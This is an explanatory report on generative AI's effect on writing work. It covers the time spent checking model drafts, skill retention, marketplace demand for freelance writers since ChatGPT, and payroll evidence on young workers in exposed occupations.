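| Model, checked, one in four rewritten | 20 | 30 | 15 | 65 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and the model would do better on a piece with few facts, such as a birthday message, which a writer can check at a glance. But the numbers show why two people can report opposite experiences with the same tool, when one person's case matches the second row and the other's matches the fourth.

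Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation with measured times. An expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert takes to review its work, *w* is the share of the model's work that is good enough, and *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. On the published tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109.

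GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as an expert, which makes *M* less than five minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so *T* is about 4 + 109 + 246 = 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With the older GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the expert would take about 464 minutes, which is longer than working alone. At GPT-5's speed, a model saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 28% of tasks.

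The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much time better models would save. If *w* were GPT-5.5's 84.9% and the times stayed the same, the expert would finish the task in about 175 minutes, 2.3 times as fast as working alone, and would spend 109 of those minutes reviewing. Even if a model never failed, an expert who still had to review every piece in full would work only about 3.6 times as fast as alone.

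The calculation underestimates models in some ways. An expert would usually repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and would review faster with practice. People's work needs review too, and Patwardhan and colleagues left that time out. But the calculation also ignores the harm done by a disastrous mistake that slips through. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and they rated about 29% of its work on them as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Most of the rest was either usable but weaker than the human's work, or better than it.

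In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons that graders gave for their choices. Factual errors accounted for only 2.2% to 3.4% of all the samples from each of four models, and missing content and broken formatting were generally more common. But a low error rate doesn't reduce the checking very much. If one of forty model-written items probably has a serious error, an editor has to check all forty to find it. She could check a sample and accept the risk, which may be sensible for kettle descriptions but not for court reports.

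The time spent checking a model's text depends on who bears the consequences of errors. A shop that publishes product descriptions unread keeps nearly all the time the model saves, while a newspaper that can be sued for libel keeps much less. Checking probably explains much of why time savings are smaller in ordinary jobs than in the laboratory, although the field experiments cover so many kinds of work that it is hard to be sure.

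### What happens to a writer's skill

The best recent evidence on learning is mildly encouraging, though people learn to write by writing and might get worse at it if a model does the drafting. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who wrote an essay with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but that estimate is less certain and could be due to chance. They also wrote better essays without AI when they came back.

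The gains depended on how students used ChatGPT. Most used it for explanations or feedback, and they kept an advantage. A small group had it write for them. They handed in better essays than the students without AI in the first session, but had no such advantage a week later, when they worked unaided. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a model of effort in which a student who can get a good essay without knowing the subject has less reason to read about it.

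This finding fits what many teachers and editors suspect, but the evidence for it is slight. Only 9% of the students who used AI, about seven people, had it write for them. They also chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the subject to begin with. The trial measured what students learned about a subject in a week, so it could not show whether a reporter who lets a model draft every story for five years forgets how to write one.

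Research on working professionals is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar tool did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Both findings are mainly a concern for people who are still learning. Juniors have traditionally learned by doing routine drafting, and Transformer argues that companies may stop hiring people for that work.

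Freelancers have less protection, because they mostly learn on the job and no employer pays for their training. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that clients now generate the text themselves and hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they once paid for original writing. Rajpal thinks writers will lose their skill through disuse, while clients come to see correction as something almost anyone can do.

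Translators went through this change earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly paid them to correct a machine's draft for less than the price of a fresh translation. But correcting a draft that reads well and is wrong can take more care than translating from scratch. Writers in the same position can earn less per hour even when the model saves them time. If a client who used to pay $60 for an article that took an hour now pays $20 to have a model's draft corrected, and the correction takes half an hour, the writer's hourly pay falls from $60 to $40. To keep the same income, she has to find three times as many assignments and work 50% longer.

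Rajpal's position paper draws on other people's research and on interviews with freelancers that were still under way. The interviews are evidence that some clients are buying corrections instead of articles, but they don't measure whether anyone's writing has got worse and can't show how common the change is. Rajpal also predicts that AI agents, which carry out a whole task with little supervision, will take over the correcting too, leaving freelancers without their old craft or a new one to replace it. That would follow if models became reliable enough for clients to stop checking the text. The rise in GDPval scores makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, at least for cheap copy, but a client who can be sued over a mistake will still want somebody to read the text first.

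## Have freelance writers lost work to AI?

Freelance writers have lost work since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers have repeatedly found that demand for writing fell relative to other kinds of work on online marketplaces, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Most estimates of the fall in the first year are between a fifth and a quarter, and content writing was still declining relative to other work in 2026. It is less clear how much of the fall AI caused, whether the best writers lost the most, and what happened to pay.

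### Why marketplaces show effects early

A shop owner who buys blog posts one at a time can stop posting jobs, whereas a publisher that wants fewer staff writers usually has to lay people off or wait for them to leave. Many of these freelance jobs are also weak bundles, like the kettle description, so the client can give one to a chatbot without reorganising anything else.

Marketplaces also publish detailed records of freelancers' work, which few employers do for their staff. Qiao, Rui and Xiong's *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* uses data from a platform that lists the title, dates, price and rating of every job a freelancer has done.

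The platforms' records leave out work arranged elsewhere, such as a regular magazine column or a memoir for a client who found the ghostwriter through a friend. Marketplace freelancers are also an unusual group. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the freelancers on the platform it studied come from developing economies, and that those who were earning made about $493 a month there. Their losses are real, but they are weaker evidence of how AI has affected a magazine writer in New York.

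### The first year after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that freelancers on a large platform lost jobs and earnings in the occupations AI affected most. In their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report losses of 2% of contracts and 5% of earnings.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted job posts and found a much larger fall. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, they report that posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. In the published version, they date the fall to the first eight months after ChatGPT's release and add that competition among freelancers increased. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and writing had the largest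 drop.

Liu and colleagues took 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023, left out image work and grouped the rest into 1,082 submarkets by the skills clients asked for. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the submarkets closest to a language model's abilities fell by about 20% compared with the others, and the value of completed contracts by about 27%. (They report 22% and 32% because they treat changes in logarithms as percentages.) The number of bids fell by less than the number of posts, so each remaining job attracted about 15% more bids. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, so an ordinary year-end dip does not explain the fall.

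That estimate covers all 917 submarkets that Liu and colleagues classed as exposed, which make up most of the platform and include programming as well as writing. Posts fell by about 21% in the exposed submarkets that involve little programming, including writing.

According to Stevens's summary in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Teutloff and colleagues found in *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025) that demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI can replace fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew.

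Qiao, Rui and Xiong counted the jobs that clients filled each week in eleven Upwork markets between January 2022 and October 2023, and compared each market with construction design, which ChatGPT could hardly affect. Relative to construction design, filled jobs fell by about 24% in professional and business writing (a coefficient of −0.276 on the logarithm of filled jobs) and rose by about 17% in corporate and contract law. Upwork's professional and business writing category covers technical, academic, grant and legal documents. The study doesn't include content writing, the category for blog posts.

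| Study | Data | What changed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, summarising Hui and colleagues | Freelancers in exposed occupations | Contracts; earnings | −2%; −5% |
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.4 million posts, 2021–2023 | Posts for writing and coding | −21% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.6 million jobs, 2021–2023 | Posts in exposed submarkets; contract value | −20%; −27% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Demand by skill | Writing, translation and similar skills | −20% to −50% |
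| Qiao and colleagues | Filled jobs each week, 2022–2023 | Professional and business writing | −24% |

### What the estimates miss

The 24% fall in filled writing jobs is measured against construction design, which may not be a fair comparison. Qiao and colleagues found that nine of their eleven markets grew relative to construction design, with photography growing by about 29%. ChatGPT did not create that many jobs for photographers, so construction design was probably doing badly for unrelated reasons. If so, 24% understates the loss of writing work. Measured against contract law instead, filled writing jobs fell by about 35%.

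Estimates for individual freelancers have a different weakness, which is that they can understate losses. Qiao and colleagues also report that the average writer's monthly jobs fell by 0.079 in logarithms, which looks like a loss of about 8%, far less than the 24% for the whole market. But freelancers often have months with no jobs, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every count first. A writer whose jobs drop from two to one is then counted as dropping from three to two, so her 50% loss looks like 33%. Writers who already have no jobs can't lose any more, which lowers the average loss further. The 8% and the 24% may therefore describe much the same decline.

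Qiao and colleagues explain why the same chatbot might help lawyers and hurt writers with a model in which *n* freelancers sell the same service. AI does a share *a* of the tasks in each job. This cuts a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, but it also shrinks the market, *S*(*a*), because more clients do the work themselves. In the standard solution to such a model, each freelancer sells

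*q* = (*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1))

where *b* measures how fast the price falls as freelancers sell more. Sales rise with *a* as long as AI saves the freelancer more than it costs her in lost clients, and then they fall. The researchers call the turning point the inflection point.

If *S*(*a*) is 100 − 60*a*² and *c* is 40, sales per freelancer rise until AI does a third of the tasks, when they are 11% above their starting level. They return to that level when AI does two-thirds of the tasks, and are 11% below it when AI does 80%. A freelancer who has gained from AI for two years could therefore still lose from the next model.

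Freelance writers and translators lost work after both ChatGPT's release and the arrival of GPT-4 in March 2023, which fits a model in which better AI reduces work once a market passes a turning point. No market recovered after an initial loss, which the researchers count as support. The evidence that law had passed its turning point is much weaker, because GPT-4's estimated effect on lawyers' jobs was −0.005, indistinguishable from zero.

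### From 2023 to 2026

The fall in content writing lasted more than a year. Chin and colleagues found that posts for it fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall up to early 2025. A weak market therefore accounts for less than half of the decline.

Over the next year, content writing's share of posts fell by almost a third. Clients posted fewer content-writing jobs than the year before, unless the total number of posts grew by about 45%. The share for professional and business writing fell by about a fifth over the same period.

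Some freelance writing work may have moved into other job categories. Among job posts that involve AI, social-media campaigns and marketing automation gained share from 2023 to 2025, and a client who hires someone to run a campaign may expect that person to write it. AI-generated written content lost share over the same period, so companies don't seem to be hiring many people just to produce text with a chatbot. A copywriter who can run a campaign has probably lost less work than the category figures suggest.

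In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each job category with alpha, Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure to a chatbot alone. They report that after ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% compared with an unexposed one, and by 9.6% over the last year of the data.

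These percentages understate losses because of the same add-one problem. Freelancers had no contracts in 52% of quarters, and a typical freelancer had about three in the others. If everyone lost a fifth of their contracts, Siddiq and Zhang's measure would show a fall of about 7%. Writing's exposure score is about three-quarters that of translation, the most exposed category. On a rough calculation, writers lost about 15% of their contracts on average and about 20% in the latest year.

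Even that estimate may be too low, because the sample includes only freelancers whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. It misses writers who gave up and closed their accounts.

### What firms spend on freelancers

All the studies so far count posts, jobs or contracts, so they don't show whether clients who stopped hiring also started paying for AI. Stevens could check this because he is director of applied sciences at Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for thousands of companies. He took firms that were paying freelance marketplaces in early 2022 and tracked their spending until the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

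Stevens then compared firms by how heavily they had relied on marketplaces. Among the heaviest users, each dollar cut from marketplaces came with about $0.03 of extra spending on AI. Among the next heaviest, it came with $0.30. He concludes that AI saves the most exposed firms 20 to 25 times its cost. The paper's figures do not quite agree, because $0.03 would mean a saving of 33 times the cost, while the 15-point fall in these firms' marketplace share and the 0.8-point rise in their AI share imply about $0.05 of AI spending per dollar cut.

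These ratios do not measure the cost of replacing a writer. Suppose a company stops buying $1,000 of articles a month and has a marketing assistant write them with a $30 subscription. Ramp's data would show $0.03 of AI spending for every dollar cut. But if the assistant spends ten hours a month on the articles at $30 an hour, the company is spending $0.33 for every dollar cut. The data would look the same if the company had decided it no longer needed articles. Stevens also leaves out spending on AI from Google and Microsoft because he could not identify it reliably.

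The fall from 0.66% to 0.14% is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of company spending and can fall when a company spends more on other things. If a firm spends $660 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers, then doubles the budget and still spends $660 on them, the share drops to 0.33%. In dollars, growth in marketplace spending turned negative only in the third quarter of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT came out.

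Stevens also chose firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022. More than half of them spent nothing on marketplaces in the second quarter of 2025, but some would have stopped anyway once a project ended. Without a similar group from before ChatGPT, nobody can say how many would have done so.

Stevens also misdates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November, and his model treats the third quarter of 2022 as after the shock. ChatGPT cannot have caused any change in that quarter. He notes that the heaviest users were spending significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in his baseline period, so their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT's release.

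The study is good evidence that many firms moved money from freelance marketplaces to AI companies during the same years. It is much weaker evidence about writers, because Stevens does not separate writing from the programming, design and consulting also sold on the marketplaces.

### Do clients still pay for skill?

If a chatbot lets an average writer produce copy as good as an expert's, clients may stop paying for expertise and hire the cheapest writer. Economists call this commoditisation, and Siddiq and Zhang set out to test for it.

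The researchers split each freelancer's profile into four groups of information: self-description, education and past jobs, record on the platform, and hourly rate. They used a language model to turn the text into numbers and, for each quarter, predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win. By repeating the prediction with every combination of the four groups, they estimated how much each group contributed to it. They then compared how these contributions changed in job categories exposed to AI and in unexposed ones.

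After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three groups of variables that describe a freelancer's skill fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed category, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the first result is partly automatic, because the contributions add up to predicted demand and their total must fall when demand falls. The price measure records how far a freelancer's rate pushes her predicted number of contracts above or below the average, so a higher value does not necessarily mean that clients now care more about price.

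A second test measures more directly which freelancers lost contracts. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more work than those with weak ones, and expensive freelancers won more than cheap ones. In the most exposed category, the advantage of a strong profile shrank by about 6% more than in an unexposed category, and by 10% more in the last year of the data. The advantage of expensive freelancers shrank by about 3%, which could easily be chance, and by 8% in the last year.

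This is what commoditisation would look like, but the evidence is fragile. When Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores at random among job categories, the change in the profile gap was at least as large as the real one 35% of the time, and the change in the price gap 41% of the time. Both gaps shrank that much together in only 4.4% of the shuffles, or 0.5% for the last year, so the combined pattern is more convincing than either result alone. The rates also come from a single snapshot in March 2026, although the researchers show that freelancers' relative rates had been fairly stable.

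Chatbots may also have made freelancers' profiles less useful to clients. Siddiq and Zhang cite research showing that AI makes it harder to tell good applicants from bad ones by their cover letters. A client who reads thirty fluent proposals may pick the cheapest because she can't tell who is good, even if she still values good writing. Siddiq and Zhang argue that this is not the full explanation, because past client ratings and employment history also came to count for less, and a chatbot can't easily improve those.

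### Did the best writers lose the most?

Hui and colleagues found that losses were especially large among experienced freelancers, and Siddiq and Zhang report the same for top workers in writing. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than less experienced ones. This would make sense if clients used to pay a premium to be sure of competent copy and can now get it from a machine, though it is surprising if chatbots mainly replace weak writers.

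For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025. Sixteen thought that AI was replacing work like theirs, but eleven of those said the losses fell on beginners, people who don't update their skills, basic tasks or other sectors rather than on themselves. One web developer said that companies no longer had any junior positions.

Both could be right, because the marketplace studies include hardly any beginners. Siddiq and Zhang included only people who had won a contract in 2022, and Qiao and colleagues included only those who had taken a job before November 2022. Someone who signed up in 2024 and bid for work without ever winning any appears in neither study. So experienced writers may well have lost more than moderately experienced ones, but there is almost no evidence on whether newcomers lost more than either group.

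Experienced freelancers also moved into other work more easily. Liu and colleagues found that people with perfect ratings raised the programming content of the jobs they bid on by about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for everyone else. Freelancers who kept relying on work exposed to AI and didn't move towards programming lost about a fifth of their monthly income from the platform, while those who moved had no significant loss. Those who moved may have been more able or more determined to begin with, so a writer who copied them might not do as well.

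Those data end in August 2023, and it has since become less clear that programming is a safe alternative for freelancers. Between early 2025 and early 2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell more than any other category's, while mobile development's rose the most.

### What happened to pay

Freelancers' earnings have fallen further than their number of jobs, so the average job probably pays less. In the study by Hui and colleagues, earnings were 5% lower and the number of contracts was 2% lower, so earnings per contract were about 3% lower. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that contract value per posted job dropped by about 9%, though part of that could be because clients filled fewer of the jobs they posted. Both studies' figures include freelancers other than writers.

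Qiao and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of writers' monthly earnings fell by 0.390, which would be a drop of about 32%. That percentage is unreliable because a fall from a small payment to none counts as an enormous loss in a logarithmic measure, and freelancers in the markets for which the paper gives details took no job in about four months out of five.

Hourly rates seem to have held up better. Siddiq and Zhang found that individual freelancers' hourly pay varied little over the period compared with how much it differed between freelancers. But 61% of the contracts in their data were for a fixed price, and a client can cut a writer's pay for an article from $60 to $40 without changing her posted hourly rate. Their sample also leaves out anyone who quit because the pay had become too low.

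In Hasan's interviews, a freelancer who does search-engine and social-media marketing said that clients now offer less for a project and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." This argument can lower the price even if the client never uses a chatbot or is wrong about what it can do. Another freelancer described an informal rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but said the price had fallen to between one and three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites and AI.

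Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up with the others, but clients expect to pay less once everyone works faster. The idea fits the earlier example of the writer who corrects drafts for $20, but only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, two of them in marketing and writing. Hasan presents the idea as a hypothesis to test by tracking the price of the same task over time, which none of the marketplace studies does for writing.

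### How much of the fall did AI cause?

Remote hiring boomed during the pandemic, and some of it would have faded in 2022 and 2023 even without ChatGPT. Clients may also have started hiring through other channels. A company that finds a good copywriter on Upwork can hire her directly the next time, and her work then seems to disappear from the data.

Neither a general slump nor clients leaving the platform explains why demand fell in some categories and not others. A slump would have hurt contract law as well as writing, and clients who left would have stopped hiring designers there too. Cuts to marketing budgets are also an unlikely cause, since in Qiao and colleagues' comparison, filled jobs in marketing and brand strategy rose by about 6% while those in professional writing fell by 24%. Demand fell in writing and translation, the work that people can most easily hand to a chatbot. The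 slump and the loss of clients to other channels matter more for Stevens's figures, because he measures total marketplace spending.

Two of the newer studies came from companies with an interest in the results. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, OpenAI sells the chatbot, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. A finding that AI saves companies 20 times its cost suits an AI company better than a freelance marketplace. OpenAI and Upwork would both benefit from the view that AI changes freelance work without eliminating it, which is how Chin and colleagues frame their results. But their figures for content writing are bad news for Upwork's writers, and the university researchers found a change in the same direction in separate data.

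The university studies are not all independent of one another, because researchers rely on a handful of platforms and several studies draw on overlapping years. Still, researchers measured posts, bids, filled jobs and contracts against different comparison groups, and writing did worse than the comparison group each time. AI probably caused most of writing's losses relative to other freelance work. A reasonable central estimate is that writing as a whole lost a fifth to a quarter of its marketplace jobs in the first year, with larger losses likely for blog posts and product descriptions and smaller ones for documents that need a specialist.

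## Have salaried writing jobs declined?

Salaried writers do not seem to have lost as much work as freelancers. Employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI has kept growing, and Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use have not cut jobs compared with those that don't. But young people hold far fewer jobs in exposed occupations than they would if those jobs had grown as fast as jobs in other occupations, mostly because employers are hiring fewer young people. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused, and hardly any of the evidence covers reporters, editors or copywriters separately.

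### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. They kept only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by beta, the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked each group from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

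The three Stanford University economists found no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% up to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 890 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

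The gap comes mainly from hiring, which dropped further in exposed occupations than in others. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this change was no smaller in exposed occupations. If firms had been replacing young staff with chatbots, more young people should have left exposed jobs than other jobs. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the records leave out bonuses and commissions.

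Employment also fell most where people use AI to replace work instead of helping with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both kinds of use with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. Use that assists people had no clear link to young workers' employment, and for workers in their forties it was associated with slightly faster growth. This fits the distinction between substitutes and complements, but the records cover how people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, not how the employers in the payroll data use it.

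### Are writers in the data?

The study charts employment separately for software developers, customer service agents, stock clerks, health aides and some other occupations, but not for writers, editors or reporters. Those three are also missing from its lists of the 50 largest occupations in each exposure group. Paralegals and public relations specialists are in the most exposed group and lawyers are in the second most exposed, but the study doesn't chart their employment separately either.

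The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* probably has too few writers in its sample to chart them. According to a recent monthly update, the sample had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, about 3% of American workers, and 7.4% of the sample was aged 22 to 25. If it included the same share of the country's 49,300 reporters, it would have about 1,400 of them, and only about 100 would be 22 to 25. A single newspaper group could change that last figure by freezing its trainee scheme.

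The sample also represents law and journalism poorly. It has few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it misses many small law offices and local papers. It excludes newspapers that closed in 2023, because the researchers kept only firms that were present throughout the study period. They got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that check covers all occupations together and could hide a different pattern in a shrinking industry.

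Few Americans finish law school before they are 25, so the 26-to-30 age group is more relevant to junior lawyers than the 22-to-25 group. Among 26-to-30-year-olds, employment in the occupations grouped with lawyers grew about 6 percentage points less than in the least exposed occupations, compared with about 15 points less among 22-to-25-year-olds. The occupations grouped with lawyers include sales managers and construction managers, so this is only weak evidence about junior lawyers.

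The fall in young people's employment is at least not confined to programmers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was almost unchanged, at 19 percentage points. It was about 17 points when they excluded technology firms instead. The industry code they used for technology firms also covers publishing and broadcasting, so this second check excluded many journalists too.

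### Three reasons for caution

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say that they do not estimate what AI caused. Their first concern is that young people's employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already moving apart before ChatGPT. Office work held up well during the pandemic, so by mid-2020 exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the others compared with 2018 and 2019. Exposed occupations have since lost about 30 points, and the reversal of the pandemic gain accounts for only 13 of them. The researchers note that a return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, when the gain was gone, but the decline continued for more than three years.

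The second concern is that comparing the most and least exposed jobs partly means comparing graduates with everyone else. Nearly all the most exposed jobs for young people are office jobs, many of which need a degree, while no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. In their primary sample for this test, which includes only firms present since 2018, the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, and the gap fell from 18 to 9 percentage points and became only weakly significant. Among firms present since 2021, it fell from 19 to 6 points and could be due to chance.

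It is hard to say which figure is better. If AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were weaker after the pandemic, or employers wanted fewer of them for other reasons, not adjusting for education wrongly attributes those effects to AI. The smaller figure seems more useful for writers, because reporters, editors and lawyers compete for work mostly with other graduates. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference.

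The third concern is that national surveys show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, small enough to be chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP payroll data. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, which include law firms, advertising agencies and publishers. The gap there was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. The sources differ mostly on schools, hospitals and government, so the discrepancy matters less for writers than the overall comparison suggests.

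Remote work is another possible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in the payroll data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other forces probably caused the earlier part.

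### The Danish records

The payroll data can't show which employers use AI, which would help determine whether it is responsible, because ADP hides the firms' identities. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*), Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, legal professionals and marketing professionals. They then matched the answers to government records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

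Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare people who use chatbots at work with people who don't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned 4% to 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT's release. After accounting for this earlier gap, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users.

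Survey respondents who had used a chatbot for work also reported how much time they saved. The table shows their answers, and its last column converts the percentages to time saved in a 40-hour week.

| Occupation | Saved any time | Reported better quality | Time saved, share of hours | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 67% | 39% | 2.5% | 60 minutes |
| Legal professionals | 78% | 54% | 2.6% | 62 minutes |
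| Marketing professionals | 90% | 70% | 6.1% | 146 minutes |
| All 11 occupations | 76% | 53% | 3.0% | 72 minutes |

An hour a week is a much smaller saving than the 40% that Noy and Zhang found in their trial, partly because the trial timed only the writing. But Danish journalists also report saving less than a third of the 3.2 hours that the reporter in the earlier example would save, perhaps because many of them use a chatbot only occasionally and have to check its output. The figures are rough, since people chose from broad bands such as "15 to 60 minutes" a day and the researchers assigned each band a single value.

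About 85% of the people who saved time using AI spent some of it on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. AI also created new tasks, and about 35% of those that people described were reviewing its output or checking that it met ethical and legal rules. Journalists mentioned fact-checking AI-written text, and lawyers mentioned drafting their organisation's policy on AI. This may help explain why the time saved has not turned into shorter hours or fewer staff.

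Humlum and Vestergaard also found much the same decline among young workers as in the United States. The number of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in several exposed occupations, including journalism, law and marketing, but it did not fall faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Across the 11 occupations, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. Even the largest effect their estimates allow, applied to the 43% of workplaces that encourage chatbots, would account for 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the drop.

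This is strong evidence that employers who had taken up chatbots by 2024 did not cut jobs because of them. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because the method measures only the difference between adopters and the rest. If a newspaper that encourages chatbots and one that doesn't both lose readers to chatbots that summarise the news, and both stop hiring trainees, the comparison finds no effect. It also misses the effect if an editor who hasn't bought any AI tools leaves a post empty because she expects to buy them next year. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge the problem but argue that such spillovers are small, because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of people who don't use chatbots said that AI had not changed their pay. Neither fact rules out a hiring freeze, which would affect people who aren't yet in the job.

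The evidence on journalists alone is limited. The survey included 325 of them, and although Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any occupation, they warn that their estimates for single occupations are imprecise. The government records give better counts because they cover the whole population. They list 9,620 journalists in October 2022, of whom 532 were aged 22 to 25. A loss of 50 jobs in that age group would be a fall of more than 9%.

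The two studies agree that young people have lost ground in exposed jobs but disagree about whether AI is the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that studies of adopting firms have problems too, since firms choose whether to adopt and researchers can't measure adoption well. The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now, and the American gap has widened since.

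### What official counts can tell

Official statistics on writers cover more of the workforce than ADP's data, but they are poor at showing change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts a 4% fall in reporting jobs over ten years, or about 2,000 jobs. Even if AI caused all of it, the loss would average about 200 jobs a year.

The main monthly survey of American workers, the Current Population Survey, reaches about 60,000 households. Reporters make up about one in 3,000 workers, so the survey includes perhaps 20 of them each month. If two more of them are out of work than the month before, measured employment of reporters falls by 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with this survey and found that the numbers for young people in single occupations were very noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survey of employers is much larger, but it combines three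 years of answers, so it is slow to reflect a sudden drop.

A decline that began before AI makes its effect even harder to measure. If a country's newspapers were cutting 3% of their reporters every year before 2022, the same trend would leave them with about 10% fewer by the middle of 2026 than in late 2022, even without AI. A researcher who found a 10% fall would have found only that trend continuing, and one who found 15% would have to rule out falling advertising as the cause of the extra 5 points. Writers also drop out of the count without losing their jobs, for example when a staff writer becomes a "content strategist" and the survey files her under marketing.

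Lawyers and paralegals are easier to count than journalists and scriptwriters because there are many more of them. But AI may both speed up legal work and bring in new clients, so the total number of jobs could stay steady even if who does the drafting changes a lot.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI, but their stated reasons are weak evidence. An executive with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. A newspaper that replaces its sub-editors with a model has good reason to keep quiet about it, since readers may object. A count of layoffs that companies blame on AI can therefore include cuts that had other causes and miss cuts that AI did cause, and nobody knows which error is larger.

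It also misses reduced hiring, which seems to have caused most of the American gap. If a magazine with 20 staff writers loses four a year and stops replacing them, it has 12 after two years without laying anyone off. Its employees may notice only that they have more work, and the people it would have hired can't know that the jobs existed. Hiring is therefore more likely than layoffs to show the effect of AI on salaried writers.

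### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Hiring fewer beginners could later reduce the number of editors and law partners, because they usually start as trainees. Suppose a law firm hires ten new lawyers a year, and three of them become partners after eight years. If it cuts hiring by 19%, it will have about 2.4 new partners a year instead of three, starting eight years later.

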